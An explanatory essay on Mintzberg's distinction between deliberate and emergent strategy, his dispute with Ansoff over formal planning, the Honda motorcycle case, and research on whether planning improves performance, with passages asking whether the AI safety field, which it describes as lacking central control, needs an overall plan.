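# Deliberate and emergent strategy, and what they imply for AI safety

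## What deliberate and emergent strategy are

A deliberate strategy is a plan that people carry out as they intended. An emergent strategy is a pattern that forms from many separate actions although nobody planned it. Henry Mintzberg, a management scholar at McGill University, developed both terms in the 1970s and 1980s, in part with his colleague James A. Waters, while studying how companies and governments came to act as they did. He found that some strategies fit the usual view of the time quite well but others hardly fit it at all. That view was that the head of an organization thinks up a strategy and everyone else executes it.

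The distinction matters for AI safety, the work of preventing severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, because people in the field disagree about whether the field needs an overall plan. Their argument is easier to follow after seeing how organizations that researchers followed for decades have worked with and without plans.

### Strategy as a pattern

Mintzberg (1978), in *Patterns in Strategy Formation*, defined a strategy as "a pattern in a stream of decisions". Most people use the word to mean a plan, but a plan is evidence of what leaders wanted and shows little about what happened. His definition let him study both the strategies that leaders intended and those that came about in spite of their intentions. *Tracking Strategies*, his later book of collected case studies, instead defines the strategy an organization actually pursued as "a pattern in a stream of actions". A decision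 is itself a sort of intention, and an observer can often see that an organization acted without finding anyone who decided that it should.

By this definition, a car maker that keeps releasing small, cheap models for ten years has a strategy of making small, cheap cars, even if nobody there ever wrote it down.

Mintzberg's group based its method on this definition. The researchers listed what an organization had done over the years, looked for periods when its actions were consistent, and only then asked where each pattern had come from. They traced most of the organizations over three or four decades and one over a century and a half. The eleven cases were six businesses, two government cases, an architectural firm, a university and one professor at that university. Because the researchers picked this small set themselves, it can show that strategies sometimes form in a certain way, but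 it is a poor guide to how often they do.

### Five terms and one example

Suppose the directors of a company that makes pumps for factories decide that, over the next three years, they will sell a maintenance contract with every pump and open a sales office in Brazil. These aims are the company's *intended strategy*, meaning what its leaders, before acting, say or believe they will do.

The maintenance contracts go to plan, and three years later almost every pump leaves the factory with one. This is *deliberate strategy*, a pattern that leaders intended and people then carried out.

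The Brazilian office never opens. The currency falls, the manager who was going to run the office resigns, and the directors stop bringing it up. The plan to open it is an example of *unrealized strategy*, a strategy that was intended but never carried out.

Meanwhile one of the engineers visits a greenhouse owner who complains that factory pumps are far too big, and she builds a small one. Other engineers copy her. The salespeople find that the small pumps sell easily, and by the third year greenhouses place a third of the company's orders, which surprises the directors. Selling to greenhouses is an *emergent strategy*, a pattern that formed without an intention, or despite one. Mintzberg (2018) tells a similar story in *Need a strategy?*, in which an engineer meets a customer, imagines a product and builds it without discussion or a plan.

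*Realized strategy* is the whole pattern an observer could see at the end of the three years, in this case maintenance contracts and greenhouses. The directors' intended strategy is the deliberate part plus the unrealized part, and the company's realized strategy is the deliberate part plus the emergent part.

An emergent strategy can become deliberate, as the greenhouse business does once the directors notice it and write it into their next plan. Mintzberg thinks good managers work this way, watching what emerges by itself and cultivating the best of it. Whether something counts as deliberate also depends on whose intentions one has in mind. The engineer meant to build a small pump, so the pump was deliberate for her but emergent for the company. Similarly, a large group can show an emergent pattern even when each member is following a careful plan.

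*Bridging practice and process research to study transient manifestations of strategy* (Mirabeau, Maguire and Hardy, 2018) includes a sixth term, *ephemeral* strategy. Suppose another engineer builds a solar-powered pump, sells four and gives up. Like her colleague, she acted outside the directors' intentions, but her actions did not last long enough to form a pattern. Every emergent strategy starts with unplanned action like hers, but much unplanned action soon stops.

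Mirabeau and colleagues are mainly interested in how researchers can tell these cases apart, which takes more work than one might expect.

 

To tell whether a strategy was deliberate or emergent, one needs a record of what leaders said before they acted and a separate record of what people then did. Interviews alone are not enough because, as Mirabeau and colleagues point out, senior managers may never have heard of a short-lived project on the shop floor, people dislike talking about failures, and after some years they confuse their current intention with their original one. In ten years, for example, the pump company's directors may well say that greenhouses were the plan all along.

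*Intended and Realized Strategies*, a textbook chapter from Oregon State University, attributes to Mintzberg the widely repeated suggestion that organizations realize only 10 to 30 percent of their intended strategy. This figure is best treated as an impression, because measuring it would require deciding what counts as one strategy and whether a maintenance contract counts as much as expansion into a new country.

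### The two ends of a continuum

Few real strategies are purely deliberate or purely emergent. Mintzberg and Waters (1985), in *Of strategies, deliberate and emergent*, treat the two as ends of a continuum and ask what a strategy at each end would have to look like.

A perfectly deliberate strategy must meet three conditions:

- The organization had precise intentions, detailed enough that nobody could doubt what it wanted before it acted.
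- Virtually all the actors shared those intentions, either as their own or because they accepted them from their leaders.
- The intentions came about exactly, with no interference from markets, technology or politics. The organization must therefore have been able to predict its environment perfectly or control it fully, unless the environment was simply benign.

Mintzberg and Waters did not expect to find an organization that met all three conditions. Even the pump company's maintenance contracts would not have met them if a few salespeople had thought the contracts a nuisance and quietly left them out.

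A perfectly emergent strategy requires consistent action over time with no intention behind it. Without consistency, there is activity but no strategy. A complete absence of intention is very rare, because people seldom act together for years without any of them meaning to.

### Eight types, from planned to imposed

Between those ends, Mintzberg and Waters placed eight types of strategy they had come across in their research. The table lists them from the most deliberate to the most emergent.

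| Type | Who intends | Who controls, and how | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned | Central leaders, in a detailed formal plan | Leaders, through budgets, schedules and checks | Predictable, benign or under the organization's control |
| Entrepreneurial | One leader, as a personal vision | That leader, in person | A protected niche |
| Ideological | All members, as a shared belief | Members themselves, through norms and socialization | One that members try to change more than adapt to |
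| Umbrella | Leaders, for the boundaries only | Leaders hold the boundaries; others choose the actions | Complex, often unpredictable |
| Process | Leaders, for the procedure only | Leaders choose people and structure; others choose the content | Complex, often unpredictable |
| Unconnected | One unit or person, apart from the centre | That unit or person, with wide discretion | No particular condition |
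| Consensus | Nobody in advance | Nobody centrally; members adjust to one another | No particular condition |
| Imposed | An outsider, or nobody | The outsider, or circumstances that leave little choice | Strong enough to dictate what happens |

An airline that must order aircraft years before they fly has good reason to use a planned strategy, because changing the plan halfway is very expensive. An entrepreneurial strategy is looser because the vision is in one person's head. That person can change it overnight, and outsiders may struggle to tell whether a new move was part of the vision or an afterthought. In an ideological strategy, such as a religious mission, the intention is hard to change because everyone shares it.

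In an umbrella strategy, leaders control other people's actions only in part, usually because the work is too complicated for anyone at the centre to specify. They set boundaries and let others choose what to do inside them. A firm's leaders might insist that every product be for the expensive end of the market but leave open what the products are. Sometimes the umbrella is a target. Mintzberg and Waters give the example of NASA, the American space agency, which spent the 1960s working to put a man on the moon. Leaders set that target, but the solutions came from thousands of specialists working on separate technical problems, and no administrator could have listed those solutions in 1961. Mintzberg and Waters call this kind of strategy "deliberately emergent" because leaders set the outline and intend others to work out the details.

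The architectural firm in their research fits the same description. Partners in such a firm can decide what sort of building they want to be known for, but not which clients will call. Each commission also poses problems that the architects working on it must solve for themselves, so the firm's specialty develops one building at a time.

When someone acts outside the limits of an umbrella strategy, leaders can bring them back within those limits, wait to see what happens, or change the limits to allow what they are doing. In his later essay, Mintzberg compares unplanned strategies to weeds. He advises managers to uproot a truly destructive one at once, but adds that a promising one is sometimes "worth pretending not to notice" until it bears fruit or withers. This advice assumes that managers can recognize a destructive strategy early enough to stop it.

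In a process strategy, leaders don't set even the outline of the strategy. They decide who makes strategy and under what arrangements, and leave the content to those people. For example, the head office of a conglomerate may appoint the division managers, set up the reporting system and expect each manager to work out a strategy for their own business. This can give leaders more influence than it seems to, because choosing the people partly determines what they will do. A leader with an umbrella strategy can reject a product for being cheap, whereas a leader with a process strategy who objects to it has to replace the manager or redesign the division.

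Mintzberg and Waters thought that nearly all real strategies are partly umbrella strategies, because no leader can remove all of other people's discretion, and a leader who defers to others on everything is no longer leading.

The best examples of the more emergent types came from the National Film Board of Canada, a public film producer whose leaders seldom dictated what a film should be about. For about two decades the board steadily produced a small number of experimental films, and until 1960 Norman McLaren made nearly all of them. His work was an unconnected strategy, which he intended but the board had not planned. The board's move into television in the 1950s was closer to a consensus strategy, in which filmmakers followed one another's precedents until television made up much of their work. An imposed strategy appeared at the state-owned Air Canada, when the minister who controlled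 the airline in its early years forced it to buy a particular aircraft. The intention in that case came entirely from outside the organization.

### Deliberateness does not measure success

Mintzberg and Waters found highly successful strategies and dismal failures among both the deliberate and the emergent ones, so they reject reading the table as a ranking by competence.

McLaren's films are an example of a largely emergent strategy that succeeded; one of them, *Neighbours*, won an Academy Award. The American war in Vietnam, which Mintzberg traced from 1950 to 1973, stands out as a failure. The United States first helped to pay for France's war there, then sent advisers to the South Vietnamese army, then more advisers, some of whom ended up fighting. Much of this was emergent, since each step followed from the one before and few of the officials who took the early steps had a large land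 war in mind. In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson turned escalation into policy. He ordered sustained bombing and sent combat troops, and by 1968 the country had more than half a million soldiers in Vietnam. Judged only by whether the government did what its leaders had decided, the escalation was a fairly impressive deliberate strategy, but it failed, with terrible loss of life.

Vietnam doesn't support the case for emergent strategy either, because a series of small unplanned steps brought Johnson to the point of choosing. The case does show that carrying out a plan, however closely, is no evidence of achieving its purpose. Whether managers should still begin with a plan is a separate question, which Mintzberg later fell out over with Igor Ansoff, a pioneer of formal corporate planning.

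### Who makes up the AI safety field

All of this concerns organizations, but the AI safety field is not a single organization. It consists of the researchers, nonprofits, funders, company teams and officials who work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a survey on the web forum LessWrong, identifies 17 directions of work and maps about 115 organizations of seven kinds: researchers, funders, policy institutes, talent training, industry, community bodies and government bodies. Hardly any of this existed before 2012. The first technical research programmes appeared between 2015 and 2017. Between 2021 and 2024, newer lines of work joined them, including evaluations (tests of what a model can do and tends to do), AI control (ways of keeping a model from causing harm even if it is trying to) and model organisms (models that researchers train to misbehave in order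 to study the misbehaviour).

No person or board can hire and dismiss people across the AI safety field, set its budget or close one of its lines of work. Funders come closest, and their influence is mostly what Mintzberg and Waters call process strategy, because they help decide who gets to do the work. But there are several funders, and some give money to or through others. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people who seek or give grants, warns that some sums may appear twice because Coefficient donates to BlueDot and AISTOF makes grants through Manifund. Safety teams inside AI companies and officials inside governments are paid from other sources, so even a united group of funders could apply an umbrella strategy, in which leaders set boundaries and others act within them, to only part of the field.

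The members also disagree about what the problem is. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for American public radio, describes a range of competing voices and ideologies rather than two opposing camps. She includes Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer who warns of losing control of AI, but also people outside the field, such as the political strategist Steve Bannon and David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI. Still, anyone drawing up a plan for AI safety would need many of these people to accept it.

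Some of the actors are also rivals. Departments of a firm quarrel too, but they do not normally urge the public to reject one another. On November 18, 2026, shortly before Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was due to sell shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had signed a public statement against the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI that it warns about, and of using a reputation for safety to court investors and employees. Its signers include Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, two nonprofits that have long warned of catastrophe from AI. Igor Babuschkin, who helped found the competing developer xAI and now runs another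 AI company, also signed.

Of the organizations Mintzberg studied, the university is probably the most similar to the AI safety field, because professors pursue their own projects and the centre has little say in them. The annotated publication list on McGill University's *Henry Mintzberg* page summarizes his study of McGill from 1829 to 1980 with the remark that strategy there "never changed on the broad level and never stayed put in its details". But unlike the AI safety field, a university has a president and a payroll, and is a single legal entity.

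The AI safety field meets none of the three conditions for a perfectly deliberate strategy. It has no precise common intention, its members do not share the vaguer intentions that exist, and companies and governments outside it can upset whatever it attempts. The field may not have an emergent strategy either, because that would require consistency, and 115 organizations doing different things may or may not form a pattern. Even if they do, the pattern could be a bad one, as happened in the early years in Vietnam.

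The question for AI safety is whether the work is better directed by a designed plan or by learning from the separate moves of many actors. With a plan, somebody would have to persuade or compel the others to follow it. Without one, people in the field would go on acting separately, learn from what works, and accept at most a few common boundaries. The pump company could find out about greenhouses by accident because a small pump that nobody wanted would have cost it very little. Some mistakes with advanced AI might be impossible to undo, so learning by trial and error could be more dangerous. But a single plan could be mistaken too, and then everyone would make the same mistake at once.

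## The dispute between Mintzberg and Ansoff

Igor Ansoff was a Russian-American mathematician who learned corporate planning at the Lockheed Aircraft Corporation. In 1965 he published *Corporate Strategy*, which helped make formal planning popular with large companies. Mintzberg, then a doctoral student, admired it. Twenty-five years later he attacked the thinking behind it in the *Strategic Management Journal*, and Ansoff answered him there. They disagreed about whether people can work out a good strategy before they act.

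### Planning as a procedure

In the early 1960s many people thought strategy was an art that analysis could not touch. Ansoff (1964), in *A Quasi-Analytic Approach to the Business Strategy Problem*, thought this only partly right, since analysts had already made good progress with military strategy. His book the following year arranged business strategy as a cascade of decisions, running from very general ones down to particulars. The pump company's directors would go through it roughly as follows, with invented figures:

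1. They set objectives, in numbers where they can. Suppose they want a yearly profit of $10 million within five years.
2. They forecast what the company will earn by then if it carries on as it is. If the answer is $7 million, there is a gap of $3 million.
3. They appraise the firm's strengths and weaknesses, and look at what its present markets and other markets have to offer. The company machines metal well and has technicians near most of its customers, but it has never sold anything to households.
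4. They search for moves that would close the gap, and choose among them.
5. They turn the choice into a programme with budgets, dates and people responsible.

To help with the search, Ansoff sorted possible moves into a grid by whether the product and the market are new to the firm. The most familiar move is selling more of its current pumps to factories, and the least familiar is selling a new product to new customers, which he called diversification. Managers still use this grid, now called the Ansoff matrix. He also advised managers to look for synergy, where two activities earn more together than they would apart, as when the technicians who install pumps can also service them.

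In *Rethinking Strategic Planning*, Mintzberg quotes a rule for choosing a move from Ansoff's 1964 article. The directors accept a move that essentially closes the gap. If it closes only part of the gap, they accept it provisionally and look for another to add, and if it does very little, they drop it. Maintenance contracts worth $2 million a year would get provisional approval, and a Brazilian office worth $1 million would complete the plan. If nothing closed the gap, the directors would have to lower their objective and start again.

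All of this depends on forecasts. Ansoff defined a firm's planning horizon as the period over which it can forecast to within about 20 percent.

Mintzberg later remarked that the book had "a degree of elaboration seldom attempted since", a comment that Thinkers50's *Strategy, Seriously* repeats. But the procedure is useful. It makes directors state their goals and shows them when they are going to miss those goals, while they can still act. It also gives them a reason to reject a bad idea that somebody powerful likes. But it can't produce a new idea like the greenhouse pump, which the directors could have tested in the fourth step only if someone had already thought of it.

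### Mintzberg's case against planning

In *The design school*, Mintzberg (1990) criticized a model that he thought underlay almost all advice on strategy. In this model, the chief executive consciously works out how to fit the firm's particular strengths to the threats and opportunities around it, states the strategy explicitly, and only then has other people carry it out. Mintzberg took the model mainly from Kenneth Andrews and his colleagues at Harvard Business School, who left more to the executive's judgment than Ansoff did and had little regard for planning departments. But Ansoff's procedure also puts thinking before acting.

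Mintzberg thought it was often a mistake to settle a strategy before acting on it. A firm may be unable to tell what it is good at until it tries, so a meeting about strengths and weaknesses can produce guesses. Leaders who have announced a strategy find it hard to drop. And if one group sets the strategy while another carries it out, the people carrying it out may discover something important that never reaches the people who set it.

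In 1994 Mintzberg published *The Rise and Fall of Strategic Planning*, which was aimed much more directly at planners, and summarized it in the article that quotes Ansoff's rule. He named three fallacies.

The fallacy of *predetermination* is the belief that an organization can fix its course in advance. Mintzberg argued that this makes sense only if the organization can control its environment, predict it, or safely assume that it will stay the same. He cited the forecasting researcher Spiros Makridakis, who considered it "practically impossible" to forecast discontinuities such as technological innovations. Mintzberg thought Ansoff's planning horizon was absurd, because a firm would have to know in advance how far ahead its forecasts would be accurate. This is a little unfair, since a water company can check how accurate its old ten-year forecasts were. But the company can't use that check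 to judge how its forecasts will hold up in a discontinuity, when it would most need to know.

*Detachment* is the belief that leaders can make strategy at a distance from the work, using reports. Reports tend to arrive late, leave out whatever is hard to count and average away unusual details that matter. Mintzberg's most extreme example is the Battle of Passchendaele in the First World War, where the plan made no allowance for the steady rain and a quarter of a million British soldiers fell. He quotes a claim that no senior officer saw the battlefield in four months. A second-hand story about one battle doesn't prove much about companies, but his remedy is sensible enough. He proposed that either the leader handles many of the details personally, or the people doing the work can change the strategy when they learn something from their experiments.

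The third fallacy, *formalization*, is the belief that a system of steps can produce a strategy. Mintzberg said that a person creates a new strategy through synthesis, whereas analysis takes things apart. He had searched the diagrams in the planning literature and found no box that explained how anyone gets the idea for a strategy. He therefore concluded that "strategic planning" is an oxymoron.

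That conclusion depends partly on his definitions. He counts as planning only a "formalized procedure to produce articulated result", so directors who go to a mountain hotel to discuss strategy are not planning by his definition, although most of them would say they were. If planning excludes all informal thought by definition, it is unsurprising that planning can't be creative. The weaker claim, that a procedure can test ideas better than it can generate them, doesn't depend on the definition, and the greenhouse pump example fits it.

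Mintzberg still saw a role for planners. In the second part of the same article, he proposed renaming their activity "strategic programming", because it is good at working out the consequences of a strategy that a leader's vision or other people's learning has already produced. Thinkers50's *Mintzberg On Strategic Planning* reports that he also wanted planners to look for promising strategies in unexpected places in the organization. Christopher Lorenz of the *Financial Times* took this as a sign that Mintzberg was mellowing.

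### Ansoff's objections

Ansoff replied to the 1990 article three years before the book came out. His *Critique of Henry Mintzberg's 'The design school'* (1991) found the article deficient in both method and facts. Ansoff was hardly neutral, since he called himself a "40-year card carrying member" of one of the schools that Mintzberg was consigning to obscurity, but several of his objections are good.

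Ansoff complained that Mintzberg had generalized from one author, describing what Andrews taught at Harvard and then dismissing prescriptive writing on strategy in general, even writing that differed a good deal from Andrews's. This was a fair criticism of the 1990 article, but it has less force against the 1994 book and its summary, where Mintzberg quotes advocates of planning, including George Steiner, Peter Lorange and Ansoff himself.

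Ansoff also accused Mintzberg of mixing description with prescription. Mintzberg had observed that organizations often arrive at strategies by learning as they go, and he wrote as though it followed that they should. Ansoff's objection still holds, because a common practice isn't necessarily a good one. The best counterexample is in Mintzberg's own research, which describes how the United States drifted into a land war in Vietnam by steps that few of the officials involved had connected.

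A related complaint was that Mintzberg did not say where his advice applied. A manager who reads that strategies should emerge will want to know whether that applies to an airline ordering aircraft, a software firm with twelve employees, or both. Mintzberg could have answered this complaint more easily than he did. He and Waters had written in 1985 that planned strategies suit predictable environments and umbrella strategies suit complex ones, but he left that qualification out when he was arguing.

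Ansoff and Mintzberg disagreed partly about the word "strategy". Ansoff objected that practising managers used it to mean a plan, which was not how Mintzberg defined it. Ansoff was probably right about managers' usage, but that is no reason to stop studying patterns that nobody planned.

Ansoff's most durable objection is that Mintzberg ignored how planning had changed. By 1991 Ansoff had spent years writing about the skills, processes and attitudes an organization needs to carry out a strategy, an approach he called the "holistic school". Mintzberg's 1994 article nevertheless takes Ansoff's method from publications of 1964 and 1965. It also quotes a 1977 publication, but in that passage Ansoff is making fun of planners who threaten unwilling managers with the big boss's displeasure. Moussetis (2011), in *Ansoff revisited*, found that academics in general had hardly noticed Ansoff's later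 work. Mintzberg's case is odder than most because Ansoff had reprinted a paper called "Strategy formulation as a learning process" in a 1977 volume of a journal that devoted two issues to a conference Mintzberg had organized.

### Each gives the other the calm weather

Ansoff conceded that the emergent model was a valid prescription for success in a "limited but important context". He meant environments that change in small steps, and more slowly than the organization can respond. He thought that when change is fast and abrupt, an organization that waits to learn from events will learn too late, so it has to look ahead.

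Mintzberg believed almost the reverse. He thought planning could work in stable conditions, when forecasts hold, but that organizations had to rely on learning when forecasts failed. Each man therefore accepted the other's method in stable environments and favored his own in turbulent ones.

Mintzberg and Ansoff may each have been right about the weakness of the other's position. An organization could face changes that nobody can forecast and that leave no time to learn from mistakes, and then neither a detailed plan nor trial and error would be safe. People who worry about advanced AI often describe their problem this way, so the AI safety field can't simply adopt whichever side it prefers.

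Mintzberg replied to Ansoff in the same issue of the journal with *Learning 1, Planning 0*. Mair (1999) sets out his argument in *Learning from Japan?*, a critical study of how strategy writers have used the example of Honda. Mintzberg said that organizations need both learning and planning, but that learning has to come first, because there is nothing to plan until people have discovered something that works. The score in the title refers to this order.

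Mintzberg's evidence was Richard Pascale's account of how Honda came to sell motorcycles in the United States. He thought it was perhaps the only factual study of how a real strategy had formed. It was a good reply to anyone who believed that analysis must always come first, but it did not resolve the question of context that Ansoff had raised.

### Two accounts of Honda in America

The Honda debate started with the decline of British motorcycle makers in the United States. Between 1968 and 1974, motorcycle sales there more than doubled, but the British share fell from 11 percent to 1 percent. By 1974, Japanese makers had 87 percent of the market, and Honda alone had 43 percent. The British government asked the Boston Consulting Group, an American consultancy, what could be done, and published its report, *Strategy alternatives for the British motorcycle industry*, in July 1975.

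The consultants attributed Japan's success to low costs. They relied on the "experience curve", the idea that a product becomes cheaper to make as the maker's total output grows. During the 1950s, Japanese firms had built up enormous production of small motorcycles for their home market. This volume lowered their costs, which let them charge low prices abroad and so sell even more. The consultants had no figures for Honda's costs, so they estimated them from its falling prices.

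Only two short passages of the report dealt with how Honda first entered the American market, but business schools, including Harvard, turned it into teaching cases. According to Mair, the Harvard version added a lot of detail and a triumphant tone, and made it seem that Honda had followed a clear and logical strategy from the beginning.

Pascale, who had written a book about Japanese management, interviewed the Honda executives who had been there. Their story, which he published in a 1984 article, was much less tidy. Kihachiro Kawashima, one of the managers sent to explore the American market in 1958, said they'd had no definite strategy for it. When the sales office opened in 1959, its stock was arbitrarily split equally among four models: three larger motorcycles and the small Super Cub. Japanese currency controls kept the budget very tight.

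The team expected the larger machines to sell best, but these developed mechanical faults. Meanwhile, staff rode Super Cubs to work, and people who saw them wanted one. Shops that had never sold motorcycles asked to stock them. The team followed up these requests, and sales rose quickly. Honda's advertising slogan, "You meet the nicest people on a Honda", dates from 1963, when sales of the Super Cub were already climbing fast.

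Pascale concluded that Honda's success was unplanned, and that the company had then learned quickly from it. He presented the story at an early conference of the Strategic Management Society. Michael Porter, the Harvard authority on competitive strategy, arrived the next morning and praised the original Honda case to an audience that had just heard Pascale dispute it. Mintzberg has enjoyed telling this story ever since. Porter was still unpersuaded in a 2007 interview that appears in Mintzberg's *Mike—you should have been here yesterday*. He said that Mintzberg would have people experiment and wait for a strategy to emerge, a premise Porter completely rejected.

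### The argument of 1996

Michael Goold, one of the consultants who wrote the 1975 report, entered the debate in 1992. He admitted that the report had not examined how Honda formed its strategy, but pointed out that the client had not asked for that and wanted to know what Britain should do. In 1996 Mintzberg gathered old and new contributions to the debate in *The "Honda Effect" Revisited*, published in the *California Management Review*, with pieces by himself, Pascale, Goold and the strategy scholar Richard Rumelt.

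Mintzberg complained that the report misled managers about where strategies come from. He wrote that a reader would conclude that "you should lock yourself in your office and do clever competitive analysis". He recommended going where the market could surprise you, as Honda's people did when they rode their own products around, and denied that this meant experimenting at random. He added that the British industry had declined even further after 1975, as if this counted against the consultants. Mair rightly objects that the decline can't show that the advice was bad, because a failing industry may collapse whatever the quality of the advice.

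Goold asked what Pascale and Mintzberg would have told the British government. Presumably they'd have said to try some new models and new ways of selling them, and to build on whatever worked. Goold thought this advice useless to firms that were almost bankrupt. According to Hansard (1975), the official record of debates in Parliament, the consultants offered three courses, which needed from £15 million of further public money, for a much smaller industry, to £50 million or more, for one that kept all its 3,000 or so workers. All three were very risky, and there was no money to keep trying things that might fail.

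Rumelt, who had written a teaching case from the report, thought Honda's decisive advantage was a better product. Goold replied that nobody could be sure British engineers were able to match it, and that Rumelt hadn't explained where better products come from. Goold admitted that his firm's analysis had not produced a workable answer either. In his view, analysis is good for testing whether a strategy could work but poor at inventing one. He thought learning from trials was good for adapting, but little help in choosing what to do once a crisis has arrived.

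Goold's point about cost also applies to AI safety, though not to everything in the field. A research team that spends six months on a method that doesn't work has lost six months, but others can learn from the result. The case for trial and error is much stronger for research directions than for, say, releasing a system that nobody knows how to control.

### How accidental was it?

Honda's success now looks less accidental than it does in Pascale's account. Otahara, in *The Industrial Divide in the History of the US Motorcycle*, reports that Japanese motorcycle makers received a market study in 1958 that a Japanese trade federation had commissioned. The study identified an American market for cheap, practical motorcycles. Honda read it and saw the opportunity before opening its American office.

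The idea was also much older than that. In the early 1920s Norman Shidle, who published an American trade journal, argued that the industry needed a two-wheeled equivalent of the Ford Model T, and that an outsider would have to build it. From one district's figures, he estimated the potential market at about 25 times the number of motorcycles then registered. His analysis was broadly right and forty years early, but it made no difference because no manufacturer acted on it.

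Mair, drawing on a history of the company, adds that Takeo Fujisawa, who ran the business side of Honda, intended from the start for the Super Cub to be an important part of how Honda competed in the United States. He overruled his managers, who wanted to concentrate on Europe and Asia. Honda had also been selling small motorcycles through bicycle shops in Japan since 1952, so the team in America mostly learned that Americans would buy them the same way.

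The decision to enter the United States was deliberate, and came from the top against advice from below. The success of the small motorcycles was emergent for the sales team, but Fujisawa may well have intended it. The plan to lead with larger machines went unrealized at first. In 1966 American sales collapsed from an average of about 20,000 motorcycles a month to 8,000, and at worst 2,000, leaving Honda with 300,000 unsold. The company recovered with larger motorcycles, the kind it had originally expected to sell. The story's lesson about learning is therefore less tidy if it is followed to 1970 than if it stops in 1964.

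A single case like Honda's can disprove the claim that a company must plan its entry into a new market in detail or fail, because even in the least accidental version of the story, the team changed its product and its dealers after it arrived. The case can't show how often this approach works, because business school professors don't usually study firms that shipped an arbitrary mixture of goods abroad, tried to learn from the response and went bankrupt. It also doesn't show that Honda would have done worse with a better plan, such as one that included engines that could cope with American roads.

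The sources are also weaker than their fame suggests. The Honda executives Pascale interviewed were recalling events from more than twenty years earlier, and later writers embellished the story. In Pascale's version, Super Cubs made up a quarter of the stock, but in some retellings Honda brought them over only for its staff to ride. Mair counted seven theories of strategy that writers had used Honda to support, several of which contradict one another, and suspected that the writers had mostly found what they were looking for.

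The consultants and Pascale also looked at different years. The consultants mainly wanted to explain why Honda was beating British firms around 1970, while Pascale wanted to explain how Honda had got started around 1960. Both accounts could be right, since a company can stumble on the right product and then exploit it through close attention to costs.

### Mintzberg on Ansoff today

Mintzberg looked back on the dispute in an April 2025 interview, which Puyt and Antoniou (2026) published in *Perspectives in Strategy* as part of a tribute to Ansoff. He recalled that as a student at MIT he had so admired *Corporate Strategy* that he proposed a thesis that would generalize its model and use it to study a company. The dean turned him down, and he ended up watching five managers at work instead, which convinced him that managing was nothing like the orderly activity in the textbooks. He wondered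 where his career would have gone if the dean had said yes.

In the early 1970s Ansoff brought together the scattered European professors who were interested in strategy. Mintzberg credited that network with making possible both the Strategic Management Society and the journal in which the two men later argued. At their last meeting, a panel discussion, Ansoff was ill with Alzheimer's disease and attacked Mintzberg bitterly. Mintzberg discarded his prepared remarks and paid tribute to Ansoff, which he remembers as his finest hour.

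Mintzberg has hardly changed his position on the substance. He said he remembered nothing about the holistic school and couldn't comment on Ansoff's later views because he perhaps hadn't followed them, which more or less concedes Ansoff's 1991 complaint. He was still puzzled that anyone would call an analytical technique holistic, because he takes holism to mean analysis plus synthesis and considered Ansoff "more of an analyst than a manager". His favourite example is now IKEA, whose website traces its flat-packed furniture to a worker who took the legs off a table to get it into his car, and to somebody who then realized that customers would have the same trouble. However, a company's own website is not the best evidence of how its strategy formed.

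He also repeated his earlier claim against Porter that nobody has ever developed a strategy through analytical techniques. Yet in the same interview he described Air Canada's strategy as very planned, adding only that the airline was not very visionary. Andrew Campbell, a writer on corporate strategy whom Thinkers50 quotes, had answered the 1994 book by saying that some companies have planning processes that add real value. The Honda and IKEA cases can't show whether Campbell was right, because that would require comparing many companies that plan with many that don't.

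## Evidence on whether planning improves results

Since about 1970, researchers have compared organizations that plan with organizations that don't. On average the planners do somewhat better, but the difference varies a great deal between studies, and nobody has shown how much of it planning causes.

### Ansoff's study of acquisitions

Ansoff, who wanted to know whether planning was a bad idea or needed more development, ran one of the earliest comparisons. He had reason to worry about the answer. Thinkers50 quotes his later admission that planning had restored profits in only a minority of firms. Most of the others suffered from what people called "paralysis by analysis": they made plans, did not carry them out and went on stagnating.

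Ansoff and his colleagues studied acquisitions that American firms made between 1947 and 1966, comparing 22 firms that planned with 40 that did not. An acquisition is a large decision with a date, so researchers can measure a firm's results before and after it. In 1970 the team reported that the planners had done better. *The value of formal planning for strategic decisions* (Armstrong, 1982) reviewed the published field research and classed the benefit to stockholders as statistically significant. The planners had set explicit objectives and used formal procedures to generate and compare alternatives, much as Ansoff's book recommended.

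Ansoff's study was one of the few of its period to measure results both before and after acquisitions. But the firms chose whether to plan, and a firm with capable managers may well both plan its acquisitions and choose good ones. Recent work on acquisitions agrees with Ansoff's. *Is There Information in Corporate Acquisition Plans?* (Gokkaya, Liu and Stulz, 2024) studied plans that firms announce to investors, and found that the announcements help to predict later purchases and that the plans improve how acquisitions perform. Cause and effect are hard to separate here too, since firms choose whether to announce a plan.

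Armstrong found 12 studies containing 15 comparisons. Formal planning did better in ten, informal planning did better in two, and three were ties. He acknowledged that the research was poor. Most of the studies did not describe what the planners did, and none assigned planning to firms at random. The studies averaged 1.5 on a six-point scale of research quality, compared with 3.0 for a set of studies of organizational behaviour. He suspected that researchers who liked planning might have found what they hoped for, but the better studies were, if anything, more favourable to planning than the worse ones.

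### What the meta-analyses found

Boyd's (1991) meta-analysis, *Strategic Planning and Financial Performance*, pooled 29 samples covering 2,496 organizations to estimate the average effect of planning. He found modest correlations between planning and nine measures of performance, but also extensive measurement problems. Miller and Cardinal (1994), in another meta-analysis, *Strategic-Planning and Firm Performance*, used 26 published studies and were more confident that planning helps. Wolf and Floyd (2017), in *Strategic Planning Research*, describe the relationship Miller and Cardinal found as "positive, if modest", and treat 1994 as the point when scholars began turning to other questions about planning.

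*Does Strategic Planning Improve Organizational Performance?* (George, Walker and Monster, 2019) combined 87 correlations from 31 studies of public bodies as well as companies, with samples of 14 to 1,815 organizations. The average correlation was 0.23, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship. Differences in planning were therefore associated with about 5 percent of the variation in performance. Of every 100 organizations that plan more than the typical one, roughly 57 would also perform better than the typical one, compared with 50 by chance. The result was about the same for public and private organizations, and inside and outside the United States.

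The effect varies widely around the average. If the true effects follow a bell curve, the spread that George and colleagues report implies that planning is associated with worse performance in about one setting in ten. The effect also depends heavily on what researchers count as performance. It was strongest for effectiveness, meaning whether an organization achieves its goals, and close to zero for efficiency.

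The result for effectiveness is less impressive than it looks, because planning consists largely of setting goals. An organization that plans therefore has goals to reach and usually a list of them to check. The pump company's directors would score well for their maintenance contracts, but nobody would have set a target for greenhouses. An organization can also reach a goal that was a bad choice, as the Vietnam case showed.

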